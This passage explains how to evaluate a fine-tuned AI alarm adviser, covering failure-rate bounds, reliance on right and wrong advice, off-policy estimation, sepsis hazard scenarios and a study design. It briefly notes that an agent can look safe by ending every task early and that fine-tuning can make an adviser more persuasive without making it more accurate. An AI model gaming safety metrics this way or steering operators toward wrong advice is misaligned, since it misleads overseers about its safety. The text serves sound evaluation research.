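Suppose the fine-tuned agent had completed its 70 blocks without one dangerous handover. That would not show that dangerous handovers never happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

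p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three (3/n) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. This approximation works well for more than 30 trials. The table gives exact values, and those for 29, 299 and 2,995 trials come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

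| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 70 clean blocks, a dangerous handover rate of one block in 24 is still plausible. A single failure in the 70 would raise the upper bound from about 4.2% to 6.6%. Very rare harms require impractically large samples. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years.

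A clean record is even less useful for showing that fine-tuning reduced failures. An agent that fails in 1% of blocks has a 49% chance of completing 70 without a failure, and an agent that fails half as often has a 70% chance. The clean record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with the safer agent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses such ratios to show that clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer.

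To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

independent trials per group. With seven blocks per person, that is about 330 people using each agent. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 trials per group.

Researchers also have to define failure carefully. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL* that an agent can avoid breaking any safety limits by ending every task early. They count a trial as a failure if the agent breaks those limits or doesn't achieve the goal. By the same logic, an alarm adviser that never recommends anything shouldn't get credit for avoiding bad advice.

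Checking for many kinds of failure creates the same problem as looking at many questionnaire items. If 20 kinds of failure each occurred in 4.2% of blocks, on average one kind would not appear in a sample of 70 blocks, and researchers might report that the agent doesn't fail in that way. A Bonferroni correction for 20 kinds raises the upper bound on the rate of an unseen failure from 4.2% to about 8%.

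### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the situations the agent will face. GS and colleagues satisfy this in simulation by resetting the environment and drawing new starting conditions before each trial. In a study with people, the 70 blocks come from only ten users. If a dangerous handover depends mainly on how someone works, such as whether they watch the gauges after the agent hands them over, then seven clean blocks with one careful user are little more evidence of safety than one. In the extreme case, there are ten independent trials instead of 70, and up to 26% of users could still be at risk.

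An agent that keeps learning is also harder to evaluate, because each user's data changes its policy. By the end of the sessions, the ten users of the fine-tuned agent may have been working with ten different policies, none of which the researchers had tested for more than about one block. By pooling the blocks, the researchers could estimate the average safety of the learning process, but not the safety of any policy the developers might install.

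Correlation also increases the sample needed to compare two agents. If lasting differences between people account for 10% of the variation in failures, seven blocks per person provide about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. Detecting the fall from 2% to 1% would then take about 530 people per group instead of 330. Adding people or new situations helps more than adding similar blocks with the same people.

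### What more raters would add

With 1,000 users per agent, the margin of error on the reliability rating would shrink from 0.73 to about 0.07 points. A lead of 0.79 would then leave little doubt that users thought the fine-tuned agent was more reliable. The users could still be wrong, because a larger sample averages out individual differences but not a mistake that most users share, such as overlooking a gauge that drifts while the agent is in charge of it.

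Medical researchers are similarly cautious about patients' opinions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that quality-of-life scales can't replace a detailed evaluation of safety, and that a report of no harmful events is only as reliable as the search for them. Rare harm has especially little effect on the average rating. If one user in 100 experienced a dangerous failure, noticed it, and lowered their rating from 4 to 1, the average would fall by 0.03 points, less than half the margin of error even with 1,000 users per agent.

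## Measurements that can show a policy is better or safer

To find mistakes that most users overlook, researchers have to compare what the agent and its user did with what they should have done.

### Outcomes in new situations

The most direct test is to give the agent situations it didn't meet in training and score the results. Familiar situations can make a policy look better than it is, as replays of the corrected board did in the gridworld study.

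Marot and colleagues ran every entry in their electricity-grid competition on 24 week-long test scenarios, in which a simulated opponent disconnected a power line about once a day for two to eight hours. The two best assistants each kept the grid running to the end of 16 of them. The winner sent a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight.

The organisers scored both operation and warnings, which matters because warning scores alone can favour a less capable agent. In a separate experiment, they attached the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that worked out corrective actions. Neither agent completed any scenario. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with the agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with the more capable one, whose failures were harder to foresee.

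The competition simulated its operators, so it measured the agents alone. To evaluate an adviser, researchers also need results for people alone and for people working with the agent. They can then compare the assisted results with those of people alone to see whether the adviser helps, and with those of the agent alone to see whether users improve on its advice or make it worse. Good results for the agent alone don't guarantee good results in use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in a real hospital setting.

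### Following right and wrong advice

Joint performance depends on how good the advice is and on which advice the user follows. For a decision with two options, such as coolant first or tank first,

team accuracy = a·f_c + (1 − a)·(1 − f_w)

where a is the agent's accuracy, f_c is the share of correct advice that the user follows, and f_w is the share of wrong advice that the user follows. The product a·f_c covers the cases in which the user follows correct advice. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which the user rejects wrong advice and so picks the right option.

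Suppose fine-tuning makes the alarm adviser more persuasive without making it more accurate:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy (a) | 80% | 80% |
| Correct advice followed (f_c) | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice followed (f_w) | 40% | 85% |
| All advice followed (reliance) | 76% | 93% |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Mistakes from rejecting correct advice | 12% | 4% |
| Mistakes from following wrong advice | 8% | 17% |

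Reliance rises by 17 percentage points, but accuracy falls by one point. A study that measured only how often operators followed the adviser would count this as a success. Even before reliance rose, the operators did not improve on the adviser, which alone would have been right 80% of the time. If they had followed 95% of the correct advice and still only 40% of the wrong advice, the team would have been right 88% of the time.

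With a = 0.80, correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so accuracy falls only if f_w rises more than four times as much as f_c. Here f_w rose by 45 points and f_c by 10, so accuracy fell. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise team accuracy from 84% to 91%, but mistakes from following wrong advice would double, from about 2% of decisions to 4%. If those are the mistakes that damage the plant, operators could become more accurate but less safe.

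The formula doesn't work for decisions with more than two options, because someone who rejects wrong advice can still choose another wrong answer. Researchers then have to score the final decision directly.

It also counts an operator who already agreed with the adviser as having followed it. Raees and Papangelis describe two narrower measures for studies in which people decide before they see the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Both measures require people to decide first, which may itself change how much wrong advice they accept, as Spillner and colleagues found.

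Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight measured how often they rejected correct advice. Twenty used lay participants, and few followed people's reliance over time. The usual experiment therefore provides little evidence about an operator who has worked with the same adviser for a year.

### Hindsight ratings and paid delegation

A hindsight rating is still an opinion, but a better informed one. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, hindsight ratings showed a difference between two advisers that immediate ratings did not.

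The value of a hindsight rating depends on what the rater knows when giving it. Liang and colleagues distinguish *partial hindsight*, where the evaluator has limited information about the outcome, from *oracle hindsight*, where the evaluator has full information. An operator who hears that the tank overflowed has partial hindsight. To judge the advice properly, the operator would also need to know what would have happened after going to the tank first, and usually only a simulator can provide that information.

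Without this information, people may think less of an adviser whose good advice led to a bad outcome by chance, as in the simulation by Bhat and colleagues. Hindsight ratings also can't reflect consequences that appear after the study ends, such as wear on a pump.

Researchers can measure trust by letting users choose whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to the agent, with a bonus that depends on the result. The gridworld study by Solomon and colleagues ended with this choice.

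People may delegate for the wrong reasons. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, they either accepted the output of a simulated AI or acted independently. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each kind of task. People's choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, but those beliefs moved only about half as far as the evidence justified. If a run of errors should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, it would have fallen to about 70%.

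People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks, even though its accuracy differed. When their estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Similarly, after an update, operators who have learned to trust the base adviser may delegate too much to a worse fine-tuned version, at least for a while. Researchers should therefore record how much people delegate throughout the study and vary which version they use first.

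Evaluators should also compare the agent's accuracy on the tasks operators delegated with the accuracy it would have had on the tasks they kept. If the agent was right on 90% of the delegated alarms and would have been right on 60% of the others, operators know something about its limits. If both figures are 80%, operators are handing over tasks without regard to its strengths, however often they do so.

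Paid choices are a useful measurement only if they are closely related to the agent's job. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a trust game in which participants had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. The game measures whether people expect an AI to share, so it is of little use for finding out whether they would rely on one appropriately to manage a fuel tank.

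### Estimating a policy's performance from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how a new policy would perform. This makes it attractive for safety because nobody has to work with the policy first. It helped to design the base agent in the NASA simulation.

*Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the records that best match the new policy. Suppose the base adviser faced the same choice 100 times. It recommended the coolant alarm 20 times, and operators cleared it in time on 15 of them. It recommended the tank 80 times, and operators cleared that in time on 40. The new policy would recommend the coolant 80% of the time. Each record gets the weight

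w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action in that state, and μ(a | s) is the probability under the old policy. A coolant record counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times, and a tank record counts 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times. The estimated success rate is (15 × 4 + 40 × 0.25) / 100, or 70%, compared with 55% for the base adviser.

The method is less reliable for sequences of recommendations because the weights multiply. A shift with ten recommendations that each have a weight of 4 gets a combined weight of more than a million, so a handful of records can determine the whole estimate. The method also cannot evaluate an action that the new policy favours if the base adviser never took it.

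*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the multiplying weights. It learns a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. For every logged step, the computer calculates a target

r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where r is the logged reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is what the new policy would do there. It adjusts Q towards these targets, recalculates them with the improved Q, and repeats until the values settle. The estimate is then the average of Q over the logged states, using the new policy's actions. Where the logs contain few examples, Q has to guess, and each guess feeds into later targets. *Doubly robust* estimators combine importance weights with a learned model and remain accurate in large samples if either of the two is right.

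Singh and colleagues tested the two main methods on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Because the game takes little compute to run, they could compare the estimates with the actual returns of six policies.

| Policy | True return | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online: random | −153.64 | 53.39 | 9,225.93 |
| Online: average | −113.20 | 59.43 | 9,236.98 |
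| Online: best | 139.05 | 62.96 | 9,244.85 |
| Offline: worst | −211.01 | 59.48 | 9,229.34 |
| Offline: average | −9.48 | 65.07 | 9,241.31 |
| Offline: best | 119.40 | 67.64 | 9,247.28 |

Two of the three online policies were learned by playing the game, and the third acts at random. The three offline policies were learned from logged play. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both rank the policies correctly within each group, which is the result Singh and colleagues emphasise. Comparisons between the groups are less reliable. Of the nine pairs with one policy from each group, importance sampling puts four in the wrong order and fitted Q-evaluation puts two. Both methods rate the worst offline policy above the random one, although it earned 57 points less, and both rate the best offline policy above the best online policy.

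The important comparison for fine-tuning is often between policies trained in different ways. In the NASA simulation, the base agent learned offline and the fine-tuned agent continued learning online, so ranking them would have required this kind of comparison.

The sizes of the estimates here don't show whether a policy is good enough to use, only which of several similar policies is probably better. The true returns span 350 points, but the importance-sampling estimates span only 14 and are all positive, even for policies that crash. Fitted Q-evaluation overestimates every policy's return by more than 9,000 points. For the NASA task itself, where the true returns were unknown, the fitted estimates reached about 58 million, and the policy with the best set of inputs scored only 2.4% higher than a random one.

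*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, points out that methods that rely on records of human decisions assume the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true. If doctors give more of a drug to patients who look worse in ways they don't write down, the drug will seem more harmful than it is.

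In decision support, the logs also include users' reactions to the old agent. A more persuasive agent may get users to follow advice they used to reject, and logs from before the change can't show this.

### Hazard scenarios for a sepsis adviser

A *hazard scenario* is a situation in which experts have agreed beforehand that a certain action is dangerous. Evaluators give the agent these scenarios and count how often it chooses the dangerous action, so they don't have to wait for rare situations to come up by chance.

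*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from intensive-care records, with a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a penalty if the patient had died. With clinical experts, the team defined four hazards and checked how often the doctors in the records had acted in the way the team considered unsafe.

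| Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Decision points with this condition | Doctors took the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

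The AI Clinician chose the unsafe action significantly less often than the doctors in three of the scenarios. In the smallest scenario, with 661 decision points, the difference wasn't significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Over 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

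This is better evidence about safety than a trust questionnaire, because it concerns specific dangerous actions and includes a human baseline. However, the counts come from the training data, and the retrained system was scored on the same four hazardous scenarios it had been penalised for, so some improvement on them was to be expected. The retrained system also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, and the four scenarios can't show whether that created other dangers. The researchers suggest adding more scenarios, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

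The doctors' figures also suggest that the definitions are too broad. Intensive-care doctors are unlikely to mistreat more than half of their patients with low blood pressure. The team found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and acknowledged that the records probably include some people near the end of life. Some of the "unsafe" decisions were probably sound, for reasons missing from the data.

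Festor and colleagues also reported off-policy estimates of 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. We can't tell from the drop whether patients would do worse under the retrained system, because its score includes the new penalties. The team didn't estimate what would happen to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, citing the problems of off-policy evaluation.

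### Whether doctors catch unsafe advice

Hazard tests of the agent alone don't measure whether a person would stop it. In the later study, Festor and colleagues brought 38 intensive-care doctors into a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. For each one, the doctor prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the prescription. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

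The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The paper's summary gives 92%, but that includes cases in which a doctor asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague, if one was available, would probably have caught many of those. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe dose.

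The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If one in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they stopped. They might also become less watchful once unsafe advice was rare. The team deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so the 83% probably shows what attentive doctors can do with obvious errors.

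Two related studies compared what doctors reported about an AI with what they did. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients on a computer. In each case, the doctor saw the patient's data, either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. They compared prescriptions for the same patient and found that the recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one.

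Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were. Their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice, so a questionnaire would have been a poor guide to the system's influence. The dose measurements don't show whether that influence was good for patients, because sepsis has no agreed right dose and a shift towards the AI's advice may help or harm.

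In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used data from 19 doctors in the simulated ward to study attention. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but most of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations. Again, the ratings of usefulness didn't correlate with behaviour, measured here by how much doctors looked at each explanation. This is weaker evidence, because with 19 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

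### A study plan for the alarm adviser

Suppose the developers of the alarm adviser have fine-tuned it on operators' preferences and must decide whether to install the new version. A study could go like this:

1. The researchers fix both policies so that neither learns during the tests. Every result then belongs to a version that the plant could install.
2. They use logged shifts and off-policy evaluation to discard the weakest candidates from the same training method. They don't use it to compare the fine-tuned policy with the base policy.
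3. They run both policies without operators on several thousand new simulated situations. They add hazard scenarios that experienced operators wrote and the trainers never saw, with enough repetitions to detect rare failures.
4. They have 48 operators work in the simulator alone, with the base adviser and with the fine-tuned adviser. There are six possible orders, so eight operators get each one. The advisers are called A and B, and nobody tells the operators which is new.
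5. Each session has 40 two-option decisions. In the sessions with an adviser, the advice is wrong in eight of them, and the researchers take these cases from the mistakes that the policy made in step 3.
6. Operators rate each adviser before and after they learn the outcomes. At the end, they choose which adviser to use, if any, for a last session with a bonus for good results.

During the sessions, the software records each recommendation, the operator's action and the right answer. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes making delegation part of the task, so that people can work manually, assign a component to the AI or take control back at any time. It would add only occasional questions about trust, for instance after a planned failure. Researchers could then see whether operators who report less trust after a failure also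 take back control.

With 48 operators, the study would yield 384 responses to wrong advice from each adviser. If operators follow about 40% of that advice and lasting differences between them account for 10% of the variation, the margin of error on the difference in f_w is about 9 percentage points. The study could then detect the jump from 40% to 85% in the earlier example, but not a small change.

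The researchers should decide in advance which measure settles each claim:

| Claim | Deciding measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators prefer the new version | Blind ratings and the choice for the paid session | No preference when operators don't know which version is new |
| The new version gives better advice | Accuracy without operators in new situations | Gains only in situations like those in training |
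| Operators perform better with it | Correct decisions, compared with the base adviser and with operators alone | No gain over either |
| Operators rely on it appropriately | f_c and f_w | f_w rises and f_c barely changes |
| The new version is safer | Rate of dangerous recommendations multiplied by the share that operators follow | An increase larger than the agreed margin remains plausible |

A policy can be better without being safer. Suppose the agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, while the rate at which operators follow correct advice (f_c) rises from 85% to 95% and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (f_w) rises from 40% to 85%. Team accuracy improves from 80% to 83%, but operators now follow wrong advice in about 13% of all decisions instead of 8%.

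The same can happen with dangerous advice. If the base adviser makes a dangerous recommendation once in 500 and operators follow 40% of these, they act on 8 dangerous recommendations in every 10,000 the adviser makes. If fine-tuning halves the rate to one in 1,000 but operators follow 85%, they act on 8.5, so the plant is no safer even though the policy is.

If the new version passes, the plant could first run it silently beside the base adviser and compare their recommendations, then give it to a few operators under supervision. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, is a useful checklist for this stage even outside medicine. Its items include errors and harms, agreement between users and the system, usability, and any changes to the system during the study. After six months, the same operators should repeat the simulator sessions, because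 people who caught the adviser's mistakes when it was new may have stopped looking for them.
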